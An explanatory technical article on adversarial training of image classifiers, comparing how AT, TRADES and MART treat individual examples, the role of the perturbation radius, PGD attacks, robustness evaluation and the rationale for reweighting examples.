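# Weighting training examples by perturbation radius in adversarial training: the AT, TRADES and MART variants

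## What is adversarial training, and what does the perturbation radius do?

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to keep its answer the same when an image is changed slightly in a way meant to fool it. Before the network learns from an image, a search procedure changes the image, within a set limit, to make the network do as badly on it as possible. The network then learns from the changed version, whereas ordinary training uses the original. The limit is called the perturbation radius, written ε. Researchers mostly set it to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that is the usual benchmark for this work.

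Most newer methods build on AT, TRADES or MART, three versions of adversarial training that give every training image the same radius. But only a large perturbation would make the network misclassify some images, while it gets others wrong even when they are unperturbed. Since about 2018, researchers have tried to account for this difference by weighting the images' losses unequally or by varying the radius from image to image.

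### Adversarial examples and the ball around an image

A network that classifies ordinary test images accurately can misclassify most slightly altered copies of them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits in the ordinary way, and it reached 99.2% accuracy on test images. A one-step attack on the same images cut its accuracy to 6.4%.

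The original image is called the natural example x, with true label y, and the altered copy is called the adversarial example x'. The distance between them is usually measured with the maximum norm, ‖x' − x‖∞, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, because each of its 32 × 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value. Image files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets each value move up or down by at most 8 on the original scale. The norm does not depend on how many values change, so an attacker may shift all 3,072 by the full 8.

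The permitted copies of x together form the ball of radius ε around x:

B(x, ε) = { x' : ‖x' − x‖∞ ≤ ε }

Under this norm, the ball is a cube centred on the image, with sides of length 2ε. The norm and radius make up the threat model, which defines what an attacker may do. Most attacks in this literature are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients through it.

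Strictly speaking, x' is an adversarial example only if the model classified the original image correctly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MART, emphasizes this condition because the model always misclassifies some training images. In training, though, the attack runs on every image, and researchers commonly call any resulting x' an adversarial example.

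### The min-max objective

For an input x, the network produces a score z_k, called a logit, for each class k. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities p_k(x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which add up to one. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y(x), where y is the true class. It is near zero when the network gives the true class almost all the probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

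Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on natural examples small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in B(x, ε) of L(θ, x', y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which searches the ball for the copy with the highest loss L. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to reduce that loss. For each small batch of images, the attack runs against the current network, and the optimiser then takes one step on the resulting adversarial examples as though they were the training data. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the function is smooth and the attack finds an exact maximiser. Neither condition holds for a real network, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss still fell steadily.

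The formulation is attractive because if the loss is small at the worst point of the ball, no change inside the ball can fool the network on that image. This guarantee doesn't extend beyond the ball, and it holds only if the attack has found the worst point.

### Projected gradient descent, step by step

A cube in 3,072 dimensions is too large to search exhaustively, so the standard substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, increases the loss. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, a step size s of 2/255 and ten steps. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), which introduced a loss-weighting method called GAIRAT, uses these values. For one image, the procedure is as follows.

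1. Add to every pixel value a random amount between −8/255 and 8/255. This gives the starting point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. For each value it shows whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry and move the pixel value by 2/255 in that direction.
4. Project: return any value that is now more than 8/255 from its original to the nearest permitted one, and keep everything between 0 and 1.
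5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until ten rounds are complete. The last point is x'.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + s · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

Suppose the random start raises a pixel value from 120 to 123, on the scale from 0 to 255, and the gradient stays positive. The next three steps move the value to 125, 127 and 129, and the projection then returns it to the limit of 128, where it stays. A value that started at 112, the bottom of its range, would need eight steps to reach the top. Ten steps cover 20 levels and the permitted range is only 16 wide, so every pixel value can cross its whole range.

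The published settings differ slightly. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps. Wang, Zou and colleagues used ten steps of the same size, ε/4 or 2/255. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, the paper behind TRADES, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) set ε to 0.031 and the step size to 0.007. They added very faint Gaussian noise to the image before the first step, because the quantity that TRADES maximises has zero gradient at the natural image and the search could not start from there. Because of these repeated steps, adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to Zhang and colleagues.

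PGD as people actually run it can miss the worst point, although early tests were encouraging. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random places around each of several test images. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses, so the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true class a probability extremely close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero on a computer, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in. A network can thus look robust only because its gradients are useless to the attacker, an effect called gradient masking.

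### What a larger or smaller radius changes

With ε = 0, the ball contains only the image itself, and adversarial training becomes ordinary training. As ε grows, each ball contains all the smaller ones, so the worst loss inside it cannot fall. A larger radius therefore makes the training task harder. In the GAIRAT experiments, which used a ResNet-18 (a mid-sized image network) and radii from 1/255 to 16/255, the error on adversarial training examples rose markedly with quite small increases in ε. At 16/255, the network had trouble fitting even the natural training images.

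Adversarial training also loses its meaning if the perturbation radius is too large. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

The perturbation radius limits the attack both during training and at test time, and the two radii can differ. When Mądry and colleagues attacked their trained networks at smaller radii, accuracy was at least as high as at the training radius. On the MNIST digits, accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training radius. Comparing a method that changes the radius during training with other methods therefore means little unless all of them are tested at the same radius.

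### How researchers measure robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, and it varies with the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a natural accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD with the same step size and radius.

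Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make robust accuracy figures comparable. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that does not flatten out when the network's logits are scaled up. FAB searches for the smallest change that produces an error, and Square Attack tries random changes without using gradients. Under this test, the robust accuracy of the AT model of Mądry and colleagues fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%, and that of TRADES from 56.43% to 53.08%. These drops are modest compared with those of 13 of the 49 deterministic models that Croce and Hein examined, which lost more than ten percentage points.

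AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Auto-ART* (2026) drew ten CIFAR-10 models from that leaderboard, with robust accuracies between 43.21% and 70.69% at ε = 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) places the strongest of those ten fifth in the ranking, so the figures for AT and TRADES above are well below the present best. Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026) gives natural accuracies of 82–94% for robust CIFAR-10 models, against a median of 99.44% for the ten best ordinary models.

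### One radius for all, and a margin to tell images apart

AT is the min-max procedure above, with cross-entropy as the loss. TRADES combines the loss on the natural example with a penalty for disagreement between the predictions on x and x', and MART gives such a penalty more weight when the model does poorly on x. The penalty in both is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k), which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. MART therefore treats examples unequally in its loss, but none of the three methods, as published, varies the radius or weights an example by an estimate of its distance from misclassification.

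Weighting examples was a later addition to adversarial training. GAIRAT introduced such loss weights in 2020, and *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applied its own weights to AT, TRADES and MART. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) also built on all three, but it kept their losses unchanged and gave each example its own radius. An earlier, separate method, *MMA Training*, also picks a radius for each example. It appeared as a preprint in 2018, after AT but before TRADES and MART.

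Any such scheme needs a number that shows how near an example is to misclassification. Both Wang, Liu and colleagues and Fakorede and colleagues use the probability margin:

margin(x, y) = p_y(x) − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x)

This is the probability of the true class minus that of its strongest rival. It lies between −1 and 1. A large positive value means a confident correct answer, a value near zero means a close contest, and a negative value means that the model already has the natural example wrong. (Fakorede and colleagues call it a "logit margin", but their formula takes probabilities.)

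Three invented CIFAR-10 images illustrate the differences. Image A is a ship that the model recognises easily, image B is a cat that it can barely tell from a dog, and image C is a deer that it mistakes for a horse. For each image, the remaining probability is spread evenly across the other eight classes. The last column gives the cross-entropy on the natural image, using natural logarithms.

| Image | True class | Top rival | Each other class | Probability margin | Cross-entropy |
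|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.00625 | 0.85 | 0.105 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.01875 | 0.05 | 0.799 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.02500 | −0.40 | 1.609 |

On these three images, the model's natural accuracy is two out of three. Suppose that PGD with ε = 8/255 flips B but not A. Robust accuracy is then one out of three, because C counts as an error at every radius, including zero. During training, AT still runs the same ten steps with the same radius on all three images, although on C those steps can only worsen an existing mistake. The margins make it likely that B would flip at a smaller radius than A, but they don't settle it, because they measure the model's confidence at the natural image rather than the number of pixel levels between that image and an error.

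## How do AT, TRADES and MART treat an individual example?

AT, TRADES and MART differ in what their attack maximises and in the loss they then compute from the network's probabilities on the natural example x and the adversarial example x'. For a single example, the three losses are:

AT: −log p_y(x')

TRADES: −log p_y(x) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

MART: −log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x')) + β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x'))

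Here p(x) is the full list of class probabilities, and β is the same constant for all examples. AT compares the label only with the prediction for x'. TRADES compares it only with the prediction for x, and penalises any difference between the predictions for x and x'. MART compares the label with the prediction for x' and also penalises that difference, so Yang, Kong and Kim (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, describe it as a hybrid of AT and TRADES.

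Only MART's formula contains an explicit per-example weight, the factor 1 − p_y(x). Examples still have unequal influence under all three methods, because the gradient of each loss depends on the network's predictions. For example, suppose the attack changes the probabilities of the invented images A, B and C as follows and produces the same x' under every method. On each x', the other eight classes share the remaining 0.10 equally.

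| Image | True class on x | Top rival on x | True class on x' | Top rival on x' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ship) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B (cat) | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C (deer) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

### AT: a built-in emphasis on failures

The network's parameters affect the loss through the logits, so the derivative of the loss with respect to a logit shows how strongly an example pushes on that class's score. AT's loss is −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j), with all logits taken at x'. Its derivative is p_y(x') − 1 with respect to the true class's logit and p_k(x') with respect to the logit of any other class k. Gradient descent therefore pushes the true class's logit up with strength 1 − p_y(x') and the other logits down with strengths that add up to the same amount.

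For images A, B and C the forces are 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95. Although AT has no weights, C's force is more than twice A's, and an image that kept a probability of 0.99 under attack would have a force of only 0.01. The force can never exceed 1, however, so it differs little among images that fail badly. How far an example moves the parameters also depends on how sensitive its logits are to them, which varies from image to image.

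Any weight that a later method puts on AT's loss multiplies this force. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) reports that two such methods, GAIRAT and MAIL, give larger weights to examples nearer the decision boundary. A weight of 2 on image B would raise its force to 1.6, above C's.

### TRADES: natural error plus boundary error

Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from a count of mistakes. The robust error is the share of examples that the model gets wrong somewhere in the ball, and it splits exactly into two parts:

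robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of examples the model misclassifies without any perturbation. The boundary error is the share that are classified correctly but lie within ε of the decision boundary, so a permitted perturbation can change the model's prediction. Of the three images, C counts toward the natural error, B toward the boundary error and A toward neither.

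Reducing either the natural error or the boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1 and the true class alternates every ε. A classifier that classifies every point correctly has no natural error, but its boundary error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a change of class. A classifier that labels every point positive has a natural error of 50% but no boundary error, so it is the more robust of the two.

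Gradient descent cannot minimise a count directly, so Zhang and colleagues replaced both parts with upper bounds that it can minimise. They worked with two classes, where the network outputs one score f(x), the sign of the score is the predicted class, and y is +1 or −1. For the boundary error, the argument runs like this:

1. The boundary error counts an example if f(x) has the same sign as y and some x' in the ball has a score of the opposite sign to f(x).
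2. Drop the condition that f(x) has the same sign as y. The count can only grow, and the label disappears from it.
3. Replace the count with a surrogate φ(f(x)f(x')/λ), which is at least 1 whenever the two scores disagree in sign.

The TRADES paper proves that its bound on the robust error is tight, meaning that for some data distributions no smaller bound holds. The loss used in training is a heuristic extension to many classes that replaces the natural error with cross-entropy and the boundary error with the KL divergence, with β = 1/λ. The guarantee does not fully carry over to this loss, because the KL divergence is not an upper bound on the count it replaces. Yang and colleagues point this out about their own loss, which shares the KL term.

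The constant β sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several values of β and attacked it with twenty-step PGD. Natural accuracy was 91.31% and robust accuracy 26.53% at β = 0.1, compared with 87.01% and 44.68% at β = 1, and 81.72% and 50.64% at β = 5. For their larger networks they used 1 or 6, and 6 has become the convention. *SORA* (2026) still uses it for its TRADES baseline.

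### What the KL term does to a misclassified example

A misclassified image like C contributes nothing to the boundary error, but it receives the full penalty once step 2 of the argument drops the condition on the label.

Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, give the penalty's derivative with respect to each logit of x' as p_k(x') − p_k(x). This is AT's derivative with the network's own prediction on x replacing the true label as the target. The replacement is harmless for image A, whose target is 90% ship. For image C, the target is 60% horse and 20% deer, so the penalty pulls the prediction on x' back from a worse mistake towards a milder one. It would be zero if the network gave x and x' the same wrong probabilities.

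In TRADES, the forces that raise the true class's logit on x' are 0.30 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C before multiplication by β, the reverse of AT's order. Only the cross-entropy on the natural example pushes C towards "deer", with a force of 1 − p_y(x) = 0.80.

The penalty also changes the prediction on x, since TRADES lets the gradient flow through both predictions. Calculated from the formula of Cui and colleagues, the penalty pushes the deer logit of the natural image C down with a force of 0.24. With β = 6 this becomes 1.42, more than the cross-entropy's upward force of 0.80. The same happens on A and B, where TRADES gives up some natural confidence for consistency, but on C the network was already wrong.

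The attack in TRADES does not use the label either. It looks for the x' that maximises KL(p(x) ‖ p(x')), which *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes as the largest change in the predicted distribution, whereas AT looks for the most adversarial point. These are usually much the same for a correctly classified image, but they may differ for image C. Suppose the ball around C also contains a copy that the network classifies correctly, with 0.60 for deer, 0.10 for horse and the rest spread evenly. Its divergence from the natural prediction is 0.77, against 0.21 for the x' in the table, so a perfect TRADES attack would select it over that x'. The penalty would then train the network to give that copy a lower probability of "deer". How common such copies are in practice depends on the network.

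One experiment suggests that the choice of attack matters little overall. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) swapped the attacks of AT and TRADES on CIFAR-10 and tested the results with a mixture of AutoAttack and another strong attack. TRADES reached 51.91% robust accuracy with its own attack and 52.76% with AT's label-based attack. With 500,000 extra training images, TRADES did better with its own attack (59.45%) than with AT's (58.98%). AT lost more from the swap, as TRADES's KL attack lowered its robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.53%, though its natural accuracy rose from 84.85% to 88.21%.

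Critics have focused on the penalty in TRADES, which pushes x and x' together whether or not the model classifies x correctly. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) lists this as a problem. In *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) argue that aligning two misclassified examples can reduce robustness. They divided the test images into an easier and a harder half and found that, as the attack grew stronger, an adversarially trained network lost more accuracy on the harder half. They instead align x' with a copy of the image altered to make the true class more likely, so that the target is right more often.

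The finding about the two halves shows that attacks succeed more easily on hard images. It doesn't show that the KL term is to blame, which would take a comparison of training with and without the term on those images. The damage may also be small early in training, when the network misclassifies most images, because the cross-entropy on natural examples dominates TRADES in the first epochs, as *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) found from the size of the gradients. (The overestimated and unstable robustness that *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines is a separate weakness.)

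### The experiment behind MART

Wang and colleagues, who introduced MART, tested how the treatment of misclassified images during training affects robustness. They first trained an 8-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with AT, using ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They put the 13% of natural training images that this network misclassified, about 6,500 images, in one subset and an equal number of correctly classified images in another. They then retrained the same network several times, each time treating one subset differently and the rest of the data as usual, and measured robust accuracy on test images with twenty-step PGD.

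| Change to one subset | On the misclassified images | On the correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation in training | Robust accuracy falls drastically | It falls slightly |
| A weak one-step attack in place of PGD | Almost no effect | Robust accuracy tends to fall |
| A KL penalty added to the usual loss | Robust accuracy rises markedly | It rises, but less |

Wang and colleagues concluded that misclassified images strongly affect final robustness, and that the loss used on them matters more than the strength of the attack. The second row fits the idea that a stronger attack adds little when an image is already misclassified. A single step is enough to make a wrong answer worse, whereas flipping a confident correct answer may take all ten steps.

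The first row is harder to interpret because the two subsets are the same size but make up different fractions of their groups. The misclassified subset contains every image that the first network got wrong, so when it is left unperturbed, the network trains on no attacked versions of those images. The other subset is only about 15% of the correctly classified images, and the network still trains on attacked versions of the other 85%. Some of the contrast may therefore reflect how many similar images are still attacked, and a fairer test would have left the same fraction of each group unperturbed.

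Other evidence is mixed. MMA, the earlier method that picks a radius for each example, trains on misclassified images without perturbing them. It scored 48.33% under twenty-step PGD in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison, against 47.55% for AT, although the first row would lead us to expect it to do badly. MMA also differs from AT in varying the radius, which may have made up for any loss from leaving misclassified images unperturbed. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) repeated the comparison between misclassified and correctly classified images for training with single-step attacks. Attacking only the misclassified images made training unstable and lowered robust accuracy. Attacking only the correctly classified ones was steadier, but still left the network less robust than attacking every image.

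In the third row, the KL penalty helped most on the images where critics of TRADES expect it to do harm. This seems to contradict them, but the experiment added the penalty to AT's cross-entropy, which was already pushing x' towards the true class, whereas in TRADES the penalty is the only term that acts on x'. Penalizing inconsistency may well be useful on a misclassified image as long as another term trains x' towards the true label, as in MART.

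### From the experiment to a loss

Let h(x) be the class that the model predicts for x, and let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a correctly classified example, Wang and colleagues kept the ordinary count of adversarial mistakes, 1[h(x') ≠ y]. For a misclassified example they added a second count:

1[h(x') ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x')]

On a correctly classified example the second count would merely repeat the first, because h(x) = y. Both cases therefore fit into one expression, which MART averages over the training set:

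1[h(x') ≠ y] + 1[h(x) ≠ h(x')] · 1[h(x) ≠ y]

The model already gets an image like C wrong, and the image lies inside its own ball, so an exact attack always ends at a mistake and the first count is always 1. With the second count added, the total is 1 if the model makes the same mistake on x and x', and 2 if it makes different ones. Wang and colleagues argue that the ordinary risk may be too hard to minimise on an example that the model gets wrong even without a perturbation. Minimising the second count is a more modest goal, since it only requires a stable answer.

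To train with gradients, they replaced each of the three counts with a smooth quantity.

The first, 1[h(x') ≠ y], became what they call the boosted cross-entropy:

BCE(x', y) = −log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x'))

The first part of MART's boosted loss is AT's loss. The second part grows as the probability of the most likely wrong class approaches one. Wang and colleagues added it because classifying adversarial examples requires a more complicated decision boundary, and so a stronger classifier, than classifying natural ones. If that wrong class has probability q on x', the gradient of plain cross-entropy with respect to its logit is q, and the second part adds another q, exactly doubling it. For examples A, B and C, the boosted losses are 0.87, 2.81 and 4.89, compared with 0.51, 1.61 and 3.00 for AT.

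MART replaces the second count, 1[h(x) ≠ h(x')], with the same KL divergence as in TRADES. It replaces the third, 1[h(x) ≠ y], with 1 − p_y(x), a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the model gives the true class little probability. This weight is the misclassification-aware part of MART. With β = 6 in both methods, the KL penalties on the three images are as follows.

| Image | KL divergence | TRADES penalty | MART weight, 1 − p_y(x) | MART penalty |
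|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.241 | 1.44 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.202 | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.207 | 1.24 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The three images have nearly equal divergences, so TRADES penalises them about equally. MART penalises C about seven times as much as A because it reduces the penalty more for easy images than for hard ones. Its weight never exceeds 1, so at the same β even C receives a smaller penalty than under TRADES.

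MART's weight, 1 − p_y(x), measures doubt about the true class, so despite the method's name it does not change abruptly where the model starts to make mistakes. A misclassified image with probability 0.45 on the true class and 0.50 on another class has a weight of 0.55, while a correctly classified image with 0.35 on the true class and less on every other has a weight of 0.65. Ranking images by this weight can therefore give a different order from ranking them by probability margin. Wang and colleagues chose this soft version because a yes-or-no condition has no useful gradient, whereas the network can lower 1 − p_y(x) during training by becoming more confident in the right answer.

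That gives the weight a second function. MART's loss has no cross-entropy on the natural example x, so the label directly affects the model's prediction on x only through the weight. On image C with β = 6, the gradient through the weight pushes the natural image's deer logit up with a magnitude of about 0.20, compared with 0.80 from the cross-entropy in TRADES.

MART uses AT's attack on every image, including the misclassified ones, where a weaker attack had done just as well.

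### How MART's results have held up

Wang and colleagues tested the components of the loss on a ResNet-18, again measuring robustness with twenty-step PGD. Removing the weight, the KL term or both lowered robust accuracy substantially. The weight helped throughout training, while the KL term mainly reduced overfitting after about epoch 80. Replacing the boosted cross-entropy with plain cross-entropy also lowered robustness, and computing the boosted version on x instead of x' led to severe overfitting late in training. Using the KL divergence in the attack did not help.

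The MART paper also tested applying the weighted penalty to a random 0%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, and robustness rose steadily with the share. The paper takes this as support for distinguishing misclassified from correctly classified images. But because the images were chosen at random, the test shows only that applying the penalty to more images helps. The evidence for the weight itself comes from the test that removed it.

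MART's results were strong for their time. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 47.55% for AT, 50.25% for TRADES and 55.57% for MART. MART also led on WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, but by a smaller margin. Wang and colleagues also checked for gradient masking. Stronger attacks succeeded more often than weaker ones, attacks with access to the network succeeded more often than those without, and an attack that uses no gradients did no better than PGD.

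Most of the advantage disappeared when other researchers retrained all three methods and used stronger attacks. The first row below gives the original WideResNet figures for the best training epoch.

| Tested by | Network | Attack | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | Twenty-step PGD | 52.68% | 56.40% | 58.56% |
| *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-28-10 | AutoAttack and one more | 50.80% | 51.91% | 51.93% |
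| Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 49.30% | 49.63% | 49.61% |
| Yang and colleagues | WideResNet-34-10 | AutoAttack | 53.98% | 54.31% | 51.84% |

In the last row MART comes third, but under twenty-step PGD it came first among the same three networks, with 57.84%. On CIFAR-100, a harder image dataset with 100 classes, however, Yang and colleagues found MART slightly ahead of the other two under AutoAttack. The largest drop between attacks is in *Uncovering the Limits*, where a very large MART network trained with extra data scored 71.08% under twenty-step PGD and 60.63% under the stronger attacks.

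Both teams attribute the drop to gradient masking. In the results for the separate parts of AutoAttack on the WideResNet-34-10, MART kept 56.30% accuracy against the automatic version of PGD that uses cross-entropy, but only 51.87% against the version with the other loss and 51.28% against FAB. It kept 58.59% against the gradient-free Square Attack. Gradients were therefore still useful to an attacker, and the problem was specific to cross-entropy, which guided the attack poorly. This would explain why the checks by Wang and colleagues found nothing wrong, since their gradient-free attack also did little to lower accuracy.

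Yang and colleagues also questioned whether the weight should fall as p_y(x) rises. If the penalty stands in for the boundary error, which includes only correctly classified examples, its weight should be largest where the model is confident and right. They derived a bound with the factor 2p_y(x) in place of MART's 1 − p_y(x) and built a method called CoW on it. The derivation assumes that a correctly classified example has a probability above one half, which need not hold with more than two classes. Image B, for example, is classified correctly with a probability of 0.45. With ten classes the factor would have to be 10p_y(x), but β absorbs the constant, so the weight is still proportional to p_y(x).

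CoW scored 54.79% against the same version of PGD that held MART to 51.87%, and 56.67% against FAB. Its natural accuracy was 88.53%, compared with MART's 83.17%. Most of its gain in robust images came from images on which an AT model was already confident. Of these, 5,072 resisted AutoAttack under CoW and 4,958 under MART. MART did better only on images to which the AT model gave a true-class probability between 0.3 and 0.5, with 78 robust images to CoW's 59. But CoW also applies the label to natural examples and softens it slightly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting. It does show that a method can reverse MART's weighting and still be more robust.

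MART's lasting contribution is the idea of treating examples differently according to how the model performs on them. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) applied this idea to training with provable guarantees, and *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) presents later reweighting schemes as building on it. Those schemes start from losses that already treat examples unequally.

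| | AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack maximises | Cross-entropy on x' | KL divergence between p(x) and p(x') | Cross-entropy on x' |
| Loss terms | Cross-entropy on x' | Cross-entropy on x, plus β · KL | Boosted cross-entropy on x', plus β · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL |
| What weights an example | Only the gradient, with force 1 − p_y(x') on the true class | Only the gradients: 1 − p_y(x) from the cross-entropy, and the gap between p(x) and p(x') from the penalty | The factor 1 − p_y(x) on the KL term, and the gradient of the boosted cross-entropy |
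| Role of the label | Directs the attack and is the target for x' | Is the target for x, with no part in the attack or the penalty | Directs the attack, is the target for x' and sets the weight on the KL term |

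## What is unequal weighting meant to fix?

AT, TRADES and MART already give some examples more influence than others through their gradients, so any further weighting needs a justification. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) gives the fullest one. It argues that networks lack the capacity to fit every adversarial example, that robust examples outweigh vulnerable ones late in training, and that the size of the loss is a poor guide to which examples matter. It also presents weighting as a way to gain robustness with little loss of natural accuracy. Later weighting papers repeat the capacity argument, including one by Wang, Liu and colleagues and *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023). The latter also argues that adversarial training makes accuracy much more uneven across classes.

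### Limited capacity

A network's capacity is, roughly, how complicated a function it can learn. A ResNet-18 has more than enough to fit the natural CIFAR-10 training images perfectly. To test whether capacity is also sufficient under attack, the GAIRAT paper trained networks of several sizes with AT at ε = 8/255 for 100 epochs, then measured their error on training images perturbed by ten-step PGD. The error stayed well above zero, and a large increase in parameters reduced it by only a small factor. On a ResNet-18, increasing the radius from 1/255 to 16/255 produced the steep rise in error described earlier.

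Unequal weighting is proposed because adversarial training has to classify a whole ball of images correctly around each training image, rather than just the image itself as in ordinary training. If pixel values stay whole numbers, a ball of radius 8/255 can contain 17^3072 different images, a number with 3,780 digits. The GAIRAT paper concludes that a network should use its capacity on the examples that shape the decision boundary and neglect the rest.

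These experiments measure what networks fit in 100 epochs, which may be less than they could fit. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* used a larger network, a WideResNet-28-10, with the same radius and attack and no explicit regularisation. Both AT and TRADES reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the training set, and TRADES did so even when every label was random. AT failed on random labels but succeeded when the experimenters added a cross-entropy term on natural examples and gradually phased it out, so the failure came from unstable gradients. Whether capacity looks scarce at this radius therefore depends on the network and the amount of training. The GAIRAT paper partly acknowledges this when it mentions "long-enough training epochs" as an alternative to more parameters.

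Loss weights may have little effect in a network that can fit all its training data. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights shifted predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs they had no clear relation to the share of test images the networks labelled "dog". When a model can separate the classes, it can always lower the cross-entropy further by scaling up its logits. In the linear case, the decision boundary then moves towards the one with the widest margin between the classes, which depends on where the points lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explained this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

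Adversarial training differs from that setting in ways that could keep the example weights effective. The adversarial examples change as the network does, training stops much sooner, and the usual recipe includes weight decay, a form of the L2 regularisation that restored some of the weights' influence in Byrd and Lipton's tests. So the example weights may matter even when the network has enough capacity, but their effect would then depend on the stopping time and the amount of weight decay.

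Larger networks tend to be more robust on test data, but it isn't clear that size is what limits the best models. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that the previous record model on CIFAR-10 was too large for its training budget, and matches that model's robustness with 20% less training computation.

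### Robust examples and robust overfitting

GAIRAT measures an example's vulnerability by κ, the number of PGD steps needed to make the model misclassify it. An example that the model misclassifies without any perturbation has a κ of 0. The paper calls examples with a high κ "guarded" and those with a low κ "attackable".

The GAIRAT paper computes κ for all 50,000 training images at every epoch of an AT run on a ResNet-18. The number of guarded images grew throughout the run, with a jump at epoch 30, when the learning rate dropped from 0.1 to 0.01. After that drop, robust accuracy began to decline on test images while still rising on training images.

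That decline is called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, people commonly train a large network for as long as they can, because test accuracy seldom suffers. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that under adversarial training, robust accuracy peaked shortly after the first drop in the learning rate and then fell on every dataset they tried.

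| Dataset | Training and test radius | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

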